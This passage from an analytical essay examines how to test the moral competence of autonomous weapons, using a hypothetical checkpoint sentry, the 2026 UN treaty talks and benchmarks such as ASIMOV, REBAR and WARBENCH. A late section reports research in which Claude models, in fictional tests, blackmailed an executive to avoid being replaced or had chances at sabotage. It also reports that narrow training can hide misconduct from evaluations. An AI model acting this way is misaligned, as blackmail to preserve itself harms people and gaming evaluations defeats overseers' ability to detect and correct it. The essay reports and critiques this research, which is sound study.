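The rules range from precise orders to abstract principles. Some depend on words such as "reasonable", whose meaning shifts between communities. Few can be understood from their text alone. The Hague Regulations of 1907, for example, forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally taken this to prohibit assassination, which a reader would not guess from the sentence itself.

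Schieman's other example, which could easily happen at the checkpoint, is an unmarked civilian van collecting the wounded. The rule protecting vehicles that carry a red cross does not cover it, and in counter-insurgency wars the rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on such vans, because fighters used them to recover weapons and intelligence. But the purpose of the red cross rule is to spare those who care for the wounded, and that seems to fit the van well. Which consideration should take priority depends on the context as well as the rules.

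The third premise is out of date as a general claim about machines. Schieman treats the limits of machines as an empirical matter and allows that they might be overcome sooner than anyone expects. In reasoning about written cases, they largely have been. A language model in 2026 can explain how the ban on treachery came to cover assassination and, given a description of the van, can identify the conflict between the rule's wording and its purpose. Schieman also expected systems that learn from data to be inadequate for all but the narrowest tasks, because they struggled with anything unlike their training examples. Current models work on a very wide range of unfamiliar problems.

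A weapon needs more than a model that reasons well about a written scenario. The scenario's writer has already pointed out the wounded man in the back of the van, but the sentry would have to detect him through a dusty windscreen. The sentry would also have to decide within nine seconds, while an enemy tried to mislead it. Testers can measure all of this, so better testing could answer this form of the argument, though it has not yet done so for any weapon that weighs reasons.

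One part of Schieman's case is harder to answer. Schieman considers the objection that commanders need only compliance, meaning a machine whose actions fit the law whether or not it represents the law, and is "somewhat sympathetic" to it. But a machine trained on lawful conduct might learn a rule that only resembles the real one. Suppose one machine sentry treats the ban on deliberately attacking civilians as absolute, while another treats it as a very strong consideration that can be outweighed. They could act identically in 10,000 trials and differ only when shooting a harmless driver would save 50 soldiers. Testers can stage that case once they have thought of it, but they will not think of every such case.

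Schieman adds that soldiers who break the law usually understand what it requires, and considers that understanding morally important. It is useful because it lets a court judge them and an instructor correct them. But for the driver of a harmless car, a guard who understands the law and shoots anyway is no better than a machine that doesn't understand it.

### Safe tools instead of moral agents

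Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, who work on the ethics of technology, oppose building artificial moral agents. In a 2019 article, they examined five reasons researchers give for building them: to prevent harm, to win public trust, to prevent immoral use, to get better moral reasoning than people manage, and to learn about human morality. They found none convincing. They think the builders bear the burden of proof and should stop developing commercial moral agents until they meet it.

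Their point about harm, that much of what people call a moral machine is only a safe one, bears most directly on weapons. A lift door that reopens when it touches a hand prevents an injury without any grasp of ethics, and calling it moral would only create confusion about who is responsible. At the checkpoint, a designer who thought this way would spend the money on the chicane, the lit barrier and perhaps tyre spikes, and leave the gun under a guard's control. Validation would also be much easier, because nobody would have to assess a machine's moral character. An engineer can find out in an afternoon whether a barrier drops within a second.

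Sometimes, however, no option is safe. The barrier that stops a bomber also traps a family fleeing gunfire, and holding fire may kill the people at the gate. A designer who calls the system "safe" has decided whose safety comes first, and may have hidden that decision in a setting. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins can reasonably answer that people should make that decision and that others should be able to challenge it. Their advice is very good for an army that can rebuild the road. It helps less when the base was attacked yesterday and the road runs between two blocks of flats, but even there it supports giving the guard better equipment before authorising the machine to fire.

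### Ruling out unpredictable weapons

Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as any autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. It would permit the rest under human supervision, with limits on their targets and on the area, duration and scale of their use.

Tests could reveal that a weapon is unpredictable enough to be banned, or give some assurance that it is not. But they are irrelevant to the ban on targeting people, which would exclude the sentry even if it had never shot a harmless driver.

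Stop Killer Robots holds a similar position and wants it in a binding treaty. In March 2026 it asked the UN expert group to treat the draft's measures on reviews, testing and training as the basis for legal rules, although the draft said only that states "should" adopt them. It has also argued that the risk of machines reproducing sexism, racism and ableism is a reason to prohibit weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the draft's provisions on predictability in its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). It also wanted the prohibitions extended to weapons that target people, but was willing to leave that to later negotiations.

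A ban on unpredictable weapons creates a problem for anyone building a moral agent, because the agent's judgement is most useful in situations that nobody foresaw, and its behaviour is hardest to predict in those same situations.

### What the 2026 treaty talks left open

The expert group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and decides by consensus, so one objecting state can block a text. The draft it had at the start of the year would have required states to carry out testing and evaluation before deployment, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". It prohibited the use of weapons whose effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also required states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during an operation. According to the peace organisation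 WILPF, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of this text grew from over 40 to over 70 during the March session.

One dispute at the last session, which began on 31 August, was over the word "realistic". The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that earlier changes had limited testing to simulations to prevent testing on battlefields, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). His latest revision also dropped "realistic", because delegations disagreed about what a realistic simulation was. Mexico and Australia wanted the word back, according to another United Nations transcript. Ukraine insisted that simulations reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain wanted to require simulations only "when necessary", since other evidence might establish how a weapon performs.

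In den Bosch's concern about battlegrounds conflicts with the case for fielding a system in steps, whose supporters expect some evidence to come only from real use. A state that took that concern seriously could let the sentry record and recommend at a real gate, but it would have trouble justifying a step that lets the sentry fire in order to learn how well it does so.

The other dispute was over the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable". Pakistan defended them most clearly, arguing that a commander who must judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful needs to know what the weapon will do and that it will do it consistently, and that an investigator afterwards needs to trace and explain what happened. Russia objected that nobody had defined the terms or shown how to apply them, and offered to work on definitions. Australia and Britain suggested adding "adequately"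 or "sufficiently". The United States opposed the separate ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate, arguing that existing prohibitions already covered such weapons.

Pakistan had the better argument about why the four properties matter, but Russia was right that testers cannot measure an undefined property. "Sufficiently predictable" is not much better defined. The sensible response would have been to define the terms.

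Instead the group deleted all four words, along with the references to design and development and to ethical considerations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), which blamed Russia and the United States among others. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), summarising an investigation by the *Washington Post*, adds that the two delegations removed a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. Nearly 130 countries agreed on the final text, the news agency AFP reported in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text kept a description of the weapons, the principle that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

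In den Bosch described the result more favorably at a preparatory meeting the following week. In the United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair explains that the remaining safeguards rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. That requirement leaves a role for testing, since an army can hardly understand a weapon's effects without trying it out. Austria complained of fundamental last-minute changes. Russia saw no convincing argument for any new restrictions and thought the weapons could reduce humanitarian harm.

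The review conference in November was supposed to decide what to do with the text. Most states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty. He writes that a draft at two in the morning still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three that phrase was gone, and states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The drafting will continue until 2028, and the expert group is to recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

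The conference did not decide how closely a simulation must resemble the battlefield or how predictable a weapon must be. It also did not adopt the ban on targeting people, which would have made both questions irrelevant to the sentry. Until at least 2028, a state that wants to install such a sentry will have to answer both questions itself, in a weapons review that it does not have to publish.

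## Can moral competence be measured?

A state reviewing the checkpoint sentry could count how many harmless cars it fires on in trials, but the count would not show whether the sentry held its fire for a good reason or because dust had covered the camera. Researchers have tried to measure moral competence by asking people to judge a machine's decisions, by using proofs or inspection to check how it reaches them, and by scoring its behavior in scenarios.

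### Agreement with human judges

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The moral version restricts the conversation to ethics, and the machine passes if judges cannot identify it more often than they would by guessing. The test is attractive because nobody has to settle first which moral theory is correct.

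Allen and colleagues saw that talking well about ethics is different from acting well, so they also considered showing judges descriptions of what a person and a machine had done. But judges might then recognize the machine because it behaved better than people do. They therefore suggested a comparative test, in which judges say which of the two acted less morally. The machine passes if judges do not pick it significantly more often than the person.

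At the checkpoint, judges would read pairs of anonymous logs, one from a guard and one from the sentry. The logs would have to leave out who turned out to be in the car, because judges who know that a family died will struggle to assess the decision by what the shooter could have known. In most pairs, the guard and the sentry would do the same thing. A sentry that matched or beat the guard in 199 pairs but fired on a clearly marked ambulance in the 200th would pass easily. Allen and colleagues accepted that a machine could pass their test despite individual acts like this, and that people may want machines to behave better than a typical human.

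Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz rejected imitation-based tests of moral competence in 2016. They argued that a machine could pass by merely seeming moral, since it might deceive the judges or give good reasons that played no part in its choice. Such a test also accepts human-like performance from a machine that may be capable of much more. They wanted testers to verify the system's design instead, so that people could see how it reaches its decisions, predict them and hold somebody accountable.

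The objection that these tests reward imitation applies more to the conversational test than to the comparative one, which a machine can pass by acting unlike any human. But a machine can also learn to win the judges' approval, and language models are already trained extensively to produce answers that human raters prefer. Blind judging, as used in DARPA's triage research, is still a good way to keep prejudice about machines out of the ratings, but it measures what the judges think of a decision.

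### Proof and inspection

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues showed in 2016 how engineers might verify ethical choices mathematically. They used model checking, in which a computer confirms that a stated property holds in every state a program can reach. Their program chooses among plans, each labelled with the principles it would break, and an ethical policy ranks those principles by seriousness. They proved that the program always picks the most ethical plan available, given the information it has.

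Suppose the sentry's program works with 20 yes-or-no beliefs, such as whether the vehicle is inside the zone, carries a red cross or has ignored the warning light. These beliefs can combine in 1,048,576 ways, far more than an army could stage on a training range, but a computer can check them all. The check might prove that the sentry never fires on a vehicle it believes to be an ambulance.

The proof takes the sentry's beliefs as given. If dust makes the camera mistake one ambulance in 50 for a lorry, the sentry may fire on it, and the theorem will still be true. The proof also assumes that the designers ranked the principles properly, labelled each plan with its real consequences and did not leave a better plan off the list. Testers would still have to measure the camera's errors in field trials, and people would still have to argue about the ranking. But the proof does give certainty about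 how the sentry chooses a plan from its beliefs, which trials cannot give because they only sample the possible situations.

Model checking does not extend easily to a language model, which has no short list of beliefs to check. Engineers could still prove properties of a small rule-based check between the model and the trigger, roughly where Arkin put the ethical governor. For the model itself, testers have to rely on inspection. Its stated reasons may not be its real ones, so instead of reading them, testers should change a single fact and see whether its decision changes. For example, they could replay a recording of an approaching car with and without a hand waving from the window. If the sentry reports that it held fire because of the hand, but also holds fire when the hand is gone, they should doubt the report.

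### DARPA's attempt to score ethics

The most ambitious attempt to score conduct in scenarios is ASIMOV, a research programme named after the science-fiction writer. In DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), a call for proposals, the agency asked for ways to measure both how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme builds no weapons. It concentrates on autonomous weapons because DARPA considers them the hardest case. (It is separate from the robot-safety benchmark of the same name in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which includes multiple-choice dilemmas that a language model recalled from science fiction.)

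DARPA's model was the technology readiness level, a scale from the 1970s that engineers use to rate how far an invention has progressed from an idea to a proven product. An "autonomy readiness level" would rate ethical performance in the same way, with separate levels for the Pentagon's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The analogy is useful because it replaces a single verdict of "ethical" with degrees. It is less useful for defining success, because people disagree about when a guard should shoot, while engineers agree on what it means for a heat shield to survive re-entry.

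Several of the five principles also concern people more than machines. The "equitable" principle, for example, requires developers to take deliberate steps against bias, and simulating a sentry at a gate cannot show whether they did.

The teams had to build simulated environments that generate many versions of a scenario and make it progressively harder. They might add more people, cut the communications bandwidth, change the rules of engagement halfway through or have the enemy try to deceive the system. Later scenarios could include perfidy, such as attackers who pretend to surrender, and orders that create dilemmas under the law of war. Testers would then record, for example, whether the system consulted its no-strike list, had an alternative to firing and could disengage.

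DARPA also wanted "test ports", points at which testers can read a system's intermediate steps as well as its final decision. If the sentry fired on an ambulance, a test port could show whether it had missed the red cross (a fault of perception) or had seen it and fired anyway (a fault of judgement). Test ports improve on scoring outcomes alone, but they are incompatible with Howard's certification scheme, which keeps the code closed.

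The benchmarks had targets for coverage and repeatability. Coverage, the share of scenarios that a benchmark can score accurately, was to reach 80% in the first year and 95% in the second. Repeatability was to rise from 68% to 95%. DARPA defines repeatability as how often the benchmark returns the correct level, but its worked example counts how often similar scenarios get the same score. A benchmark that made the same error every time would do very well on that measure. To check for correctness, someone would need to know the right level already.

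DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December. The published descriptions of four projects show quite different methods:

- CoVar, which according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024) received $8 million, represents scenarios and the commander's intent as knowledge graphs, or networks of linked facts. It derives an "ethical challenge rating" from them, as described in Content Engine's *CoVar Awarded DARPA Contract to Define Ethical Standards for Future Autonomous Systems*.
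- Kitware (2024), with $3.9 million, breaks military values down into behaviours that a simulator can record.
- Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use a language model to help alter scenarios in small steps and find out which changes affect a system's ethical behaviour.
- The University of New South Wales (UNSW) leads a project called "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems". ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* quotes its leader, Deane-Peter Baker, who wants to assess particular systems because the international debate has stayed too general.

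The other contracts went to Lockheed Martin, RTX and Systems & Technology Research.

The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for limits on military robots, told The New Republic that ethics isn't quantitative, because people build moral character over a lifetime by making poor decisions and learning from them. That may be true of how people become good, but a validator only has to find out whether a machine chooses acceptably at one gate, and some of that can be counted. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, said it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics at all.

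### The first published scores

The two phases were to last 24 months. No results for the whole programme appear to be public as of early December 2026, but *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that very probably came out of it. The paper acknowledges DARPA funding without naming the programme, and its team and vocabulary match those of Kitware's project.

REBAR divides the five principles into 135 measurable behaviours. For each behaviour, a table converts conditions into a difficulty score from 0 to 100. For spotting a vehicle from a drone, example conditions are the hours until solar noon, rain, fog and altitude. A scenario's difficulty is the lowest score among its conditions, so a system never gets credit for handling harder conditions than it faced. The system passes a run if, for instance, it detects the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that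 contain it. Its "confidence" is the share of runs it passes.

Diller and colleagues tried this on a simulated drone that searched for targets such as a mobile radar. Across 215 configurations, they varied how well the target was hidden, how many civilians were present and how close they were. The drone classified objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to bystanders when it should have refrained, even at low difficulty. They concluded that it should not be deployed where bystanders are likely. Grading these abilities separately was valuable because a single combined grade could have hidden this failure behind the drone's skill at finding radars.

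However, the score can rise when a system performs worse. In the researchers' example, a system that passes every item scores 30, the difficulty of the easiest item. When it fails that item in the next run, the item drops out of the calculation and the score rises to 50, while confidence falls to 66%. A procurement official who looked only at the score would prefer the run with the failure.

### Two versions of the checkpoint

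The same method can score two versions of the checkpoint case. In the first, the army has announced a curfew and closed the road, and a single car drives round the barrier in daylight. In the second, shelling has begun in the next district, and a car speeds at dusk towards a gate where people are queuing. The ratings below are invented, and higher numbers mean harder conditions.

| Condition | Curfew | Shelling |
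|---|---|---|
| View of the driver | 10 | 80 |
| People near the line of fire | 20 | 70 |
| Likelihood that a speeding driver is harmless | 30 | 90 |
| Time to decide (nine seconds) | 40 | 40 |
| **Lowest rating** | 10 | 40 |
| **Average rating** | 25 | 70 |
| **Highest rating** | 40 | 90 |

Under REBAR's rule, the curfew version has a difficulty of 10 and the shelling version 40. If the sentry acted acceptably in 196 of 200 curfew runs and 130 of 200 shelling runs, it would be ready for level 10 with 98% confidence and for level 40 with 65%. These separate figures are more informative than an overall pass rate of 81.5%.

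But the shelling version scores only 40 because the time limit is the same in both. If testers added rain to the list and rated it 10 because the evening was dry, the shelling version's score would also drop to 10, although nothing on the road had changed. An average would avoid this but would let a clear view offset a crowd in the line of fire. Publishing the whole column of ratings would be safer.

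The table also mixes different kinds of difficulty. Dusk makes it hard to see who is in the car, while the likelihood that the driver is fleeing makes it hard to decide what to do even with a perfect view. A sentry with a better camera could therefore score higher without judging any better. Testers should also run the scenarios while giving the software perfect information, which REBAR allows.

Combining moral considerations into one number raises a further problem, because the ranking can depend on how each consideration is weighted. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, defence-funded work at UNSW, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) tried to derive the weights from simulations. In their invented example, one scenario scores 15 for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, and another scores 8 and 10. The programme should give the higher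 rank to the scenario where using the weapon is more favourable. With weights of 0.54 and 0.46, based on the variation in the simulated data, the first scenario ranks higher, by 9.94 to 8.92. When they added an expert's expectations, the weights became 0.07 and 0.93, and the second scenario ranked higher, by 9.86 to 4.77.

Akay and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that human judgement matters. Yet the expert had not said that proportionality was 13 times as important. Their formula for an attribute's weight starts from the divergence

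D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

where p describes how the attribute's variation was spread across the two scenarios and q how the expert expected it to be spread. For proportionality, p was 0.2 and 0.8 and q was 0.1 and 0.9. For force protection, the two were closer together. Proportionality therefore got nearly all the weight because the expert had predicted it less accurately. A perfect prediction would have given it no weight at all. Their data-driven approach has a similar flaw, since they suggest that casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario. Variation tells a tester which measurements distinguish one scenario from another, but it is a poor guide to what matters morally.

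### Language models in simulated wars

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how language models choose targets without being told to break the law. In each of 90 simulations, one model controlled six fictional nations during an air conflict set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. On each of 14 turns, the model chose up to three actions for each nation from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomacy to attacks. Five of the actions were strikes on civilian sites, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five were strikes on dual-use sites, such as bridges and power plants, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

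Drinkall counted civilian strikes as a legal "red line" and dual-use strikes as a "grey zone", because attacks on dual-use sites may be lawful. The results, averaged over 30 simulations for each model, were as follows:

| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
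| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA and Gemini. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes, and the region made little difference overall.

Two further measures covered moral risk. Drinkall assigned each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three similar past attacks. The figures ranged from 5 for a bridge to 210 for a hospital and 221 for a residential city. One measure averaged these figures over a model's strikes, and the other took the highest figure in each simulation. The average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A sentry that behaves well in its first hour could likewise behave worse after a long night of alarms, so there is good reason to test sequences of decisions as well as single ones.

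The average can mislead, though. A model that struck one hospital would score 210. If it also struck nine bridges, its score would fall to 25.5, even though expected deaths would rise. Total expected deaths would be a better measure.

The models sometimes chose plainly unlawful targets, which is disturbing, but these numbers do not measure how often a model would do so in a real headquarters. Drinkall acknowledges that half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that there was no human baseline. Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions. Even LLaMA's civilian strikes made up little more than 1% of that maximum, whereas random choices would have produced about 42 such strikes. The menu also labelled the hospital as a hospital, so the models did not have to identify it themselves.

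The models in that study are now old. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model wrote its own plan, and the researchers measured how often it complied with the law of war. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92.0% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied 31% to 38.5% of the time. Disproportionate force made up 38% of violations, and attacks on protected sites 27%.

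The small models matter because a weapon may lose its connection to a data centre. On a gaming laptop they took 27 to 31 seconds on average to decide, and the car would have reached the gate long before then. Compressing them saved some time but made their judgement worse. Under the heaviest compression, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. Models should therefore be tested again after compression, as they should after retraining.

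Poor information also worsened the large models' decisions. When the researchers replaced 40% of the tactical facts with contradictory reports, the quality of Claude's decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a 0-to-1 scale. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the conflict. Asking the models to reason explicitly before deciding raised legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, apparently because they were more likely to mention the legal constraints.

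The ranking of the best models is less certain than the gap between large and small ones. The three AI judges that did the scoring were also among the models being tested. On a sample of 27 cases, AI judges with an expert checklist matched human experts 88.9% of the time on average, compared with 71.1% without one. Agreement of 88.9% is respectable, but the remaining errors could easily change the order of models 3.5 points apart. Neither study covers the models released in the second half of 2026, which may well do better.

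### Who writes the answer key?

Every score for moral competence depends on someone's view of the right answer. Li and colleagues had three experts in military law turn broad principles into checklists. These made the grading more consistent, partly because the experts had settled the disputed questions in advance. Three other experts might have settled the questions about proportionality differently, since the treaty gives no formula for it.

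ASIMOV takes the correct answers for its benchmarks from "military operational values", which DARPA defines as the principles that guide military personnel in operations, including the law of war and the rules of engagement. An advisory group on ethical, legal and social questions adds outside views. A philosopher whose team had failed to win a contract complained to The New Republic that Raytheon, now part of RTX, would be working out the ethics of weapons it was going to make. DARPA's plan for government teams to check the benchmarks independently reduces that conflict of interest. It does less for people who drive through checkpoints, who are most at risk if the answers are too lenient and have no obvious role in writing them.

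REBAR lets users adjust the difficulty tables. This makes sense for a desert base that never has fog, but it also lets a buyer raise a weapon's apparent readiness by rating the same conditions as harder. A certificate should include the table used to produce it, and someone other than the buyer should approve any change to the table.

A single percentage can be seriously misleading where experts disagree. Suppose a panel agrees almost unanimously on 80 of 100 checkpoint scenarios and splits six to four on the other 20. One sentry gets all 80 clear cases right and sides with the majority in half of the disputed ones. Another sides with the majority in every disputed case but gets ten clear ones wrong, perhaps by firing on people with their hands up. Both score 90%, but the second is obviously worse. Testers should therefore report the two groups separately and treat an error in a clear case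 as much more serious than a departure from the majority in a disputed one.

*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to test the disputed cases by modelling objective measurements separately from stakeholders' value judgements about them. The method, from MIT and Saab, uses both to choose which scenario to test next. At the checkpoint, the measurements might include how long the driver had to react and how many people stood near the gate. A commander and a resident of the street could rank the same results differently. The method doesn't settle whose ranking should prevail, but it shows whether they disagree about what the sentry does or about how much risk is fair. Chuchu Fan, the senior researcher, told MIT News that the aim was to discover "unknown unknowns" before anything bad happens.

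### Is following the commander's intent a moral skill?

DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent a key facet of ASIMOV. The intent is the purpose behind an order, which subordinates need to know so they can adapt when the plan fails. Suppose a commander tells the sentry to stop every car that crosses the line, to protect the base and keep the road safe for residents. An ambulance with failed brakes then rolls across it. The sentry would fire if it followed only the wording of the order, but if it understood the purpose, it would drop the barrier and clear people out of the way.

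Understanding a commander's intent is part of moral competence, but its value depends on the commander's purpose. If the commander wants to frighten residents off the road, a sentry that understands this will be better at doing wrong. Tests in which every order is lawful cannot distinguish a machine that respects the law from one that only obeys orders. Testers would need to include some unlawful orders and some lawful ones that sound harsh, and check that the sentry refuses only the unlawful ones.

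Counting refusals is not enough to measure moral competence. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%, yet Claude complied with the law more often. The three commercial models refused every scenario based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any scenario set in the post-Soviet region, where the violence was similar. Li and colleagues attribute this to filters for sensitive topics. Since the researchers had removed the country names, it also suggests that the models could still identify the conflict.

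The New Republic asked whether a weapon with a conscience would eventually stop obeying orders. An army should want the weapon to disobey in some cases, just as it expects soldiers to refuse a clearly criminal order. But it cannot use a sentry whose refusals nobody can predict, because a refusal at the wrong moment could let a bomber through. One remedy is to limit the machine to the narrow veto that Galliott and colleagues favour, and leave every other objection to a person.

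The judgement of the officer who sets up the sentry can be tested as well. *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bartelt, 2026) describes training software at the US military academy at West Point that scores how a commander divides tasks between soldiers and autonomous weapons. The score is a statistical model's confidence that each choice complies with the law of war, and the software shows which facts affected it most. Its answer key is open to the same disputes as any other. But the software would let an army test the officer along with the sentry, and an officer who gets a low score can explain why they think the software is wrong.

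## Does good behaviour in civilian settings carry over to war?

A test score measures how a machine behaved in the scenarios its testers ran. Developers who start the sentry at a hospital also assume what researchers call transfer, meaning that what it learns there will still apply at a gate under attack.

Transfer can mean that training a sentry to treat hospital visitors well also makes it treat drivers at the checkpoint better. It can also mean that the sentries with the best hospital scores do best at the checkpoint. Training could help even if the scores predicted nothing. If a year at the hospital halved every sentry's errors at the checkpoint, the year would be worthwhile, but the hospital scores might still not help an army choose which sentry to buy.

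For good behaviour to carry over to war, an artificial agent must have learned it for the right reason. Suppose an AI sentry at a hospital learns to wait a moment before lowering the barrier in front of a car that swerves. It may have learned that a swerving driver could be ill, or only that stopping such cars led to complaints and a lower rating. Observers at the hospital couldn't tell which, because the sentry would behave the same way in both cases. At a military checkpoint, where nobody files complaints, a sentry that had learned only to avoid them would have no reason to wait.

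### What changes at the gate

The correct action at the checkpoint sometimes involves killing someone, which it never does at the hospital. Even police work has stricter rules on killing than war does. Police may generally use lethal force only against an imminent threat, while the law of war lets soldiers attack enemy fighters who are asleep or retreating, provided they have not surrendered and are not otherwise out of the fight. The sentry would have to learn when it may kill, which its civilian work never taught, while keeping the restraint it learned there.

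Attackers can also exploit the sentry's restraint. Suppose that 200 frightened families a year hang a white cloth from the car window, and the sentry learns, correctly at first, to hold fire when it sees one. Then attackers notice, and the next year all ten bombers hang out a white cloth too. The same software still spares the 200 families, but it now lets every bomb through. Ignoring white cloths would be worse for the families, who are in 200 of the 210 cars displaying one. A record of good behaviour in a hospital could not show how the sentry would handle this, because nobody there gains from exploiting that behaviour.

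An artificial sentry also has less information in war. At a hospital, a sentry that is unsure can call a guard to walk over and ask, and its developers would be right to reward it for calling. At the checkpoint, the guard has nine seconds, and jamming may have cut the sentry off from everyone. Asking for help there means holding fire, which may be the right choice but is riskier than calling a guard at the hospital.

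The orders also change with the mission. A hospital might keep the same instructions for years, whereas a commander might declare a curfew on Monday, lift it on Thursday and forbid warning shots on Friday because a market has reopened. The sentry would have to adopt each set of orders immediately and still refuse any order that broke the law of war. Thousands of decisions under one policy give it practice in following that policy, but provide little evidence of how quickly it could switch to a new one.

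### Moral training can generalise

The most useful evidence on transfer comes from language models doing simulated office work, which is very different from working at a military checkpoint. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one test, a model handling a company's email read that it was about to be replaced and that the man in charge of the shutdown was having an affair. In some runs it blackmailed him. In other tests, the model had a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

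Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the problem mainly to a gap in the training. Nearly all the examples that taught the models to be harmless were conversations, but in these tests the models acted on their own, using tools such as email. Good conduct had not carried over from conversation to independent action, a much smaller change than the one from a hospital to a war.

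The researchers then gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the model does the right thing | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
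| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The most encouraging result for anyone who favours a civilian stage comes from the advice conversations. In these, a person faces the dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by dodging oversight, and the model only gives advice. Yet the model then behaved better when it had to act. It also did best on a broader automated audit that covered other kinds of misconduct.

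The quality of the reasoning in the answers mattered greatly. To produce the advice, a model drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misconduct rose to 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This suggests that developers of the hospital sentry should train it on explanations of why a good guard waits for a swerving car, as well as on recordings of guards waiting.

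But in all three tests the right answer was to refrain from something, so a model that refused to do anything would have had a perfect score. The results therefore cannot show whether moral training helps a machine to use force when it should. The tests also included nobody who was trying to exploit the model's scruples. The improvement may also depend on details that an army would change. An army would probably give its sentry a name other than Claude, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

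### Where the training stays narrow

The same research found that training models on dilemmas like those in the tests improved their test scores but did not reduce misconduct on separate audits that put them in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without removing much of it.

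A contractor who knew roughly what the army's checkpoint exam contained would be tempted to train the sentry on thousands of similar checkpoints. The sentry would then pass, and the army would lose its best way of finding the sentry's faults.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results for one model trained on documents about AI behaviour. On realistic chat and agent tests, the model scored much the same whether the documents described well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The documents about badly behaved AI did make it worse in situations close to their subject matter, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, whereas Anthropic's improvements survived its later training. The two companies used different models and documents, so both results may be right, but a developer cannot assume that a method will work on a new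 machine because it worked on Claude.

In December, seven months after the work on dilemmas, Lindsey (2026), a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as it should) often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, because they show what careful training can do, while Lindsey describes what often happens. A validator should expect the sentry's training to have the same limits until its developer produces evidence otherwise.

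### Real systems taken for simulations

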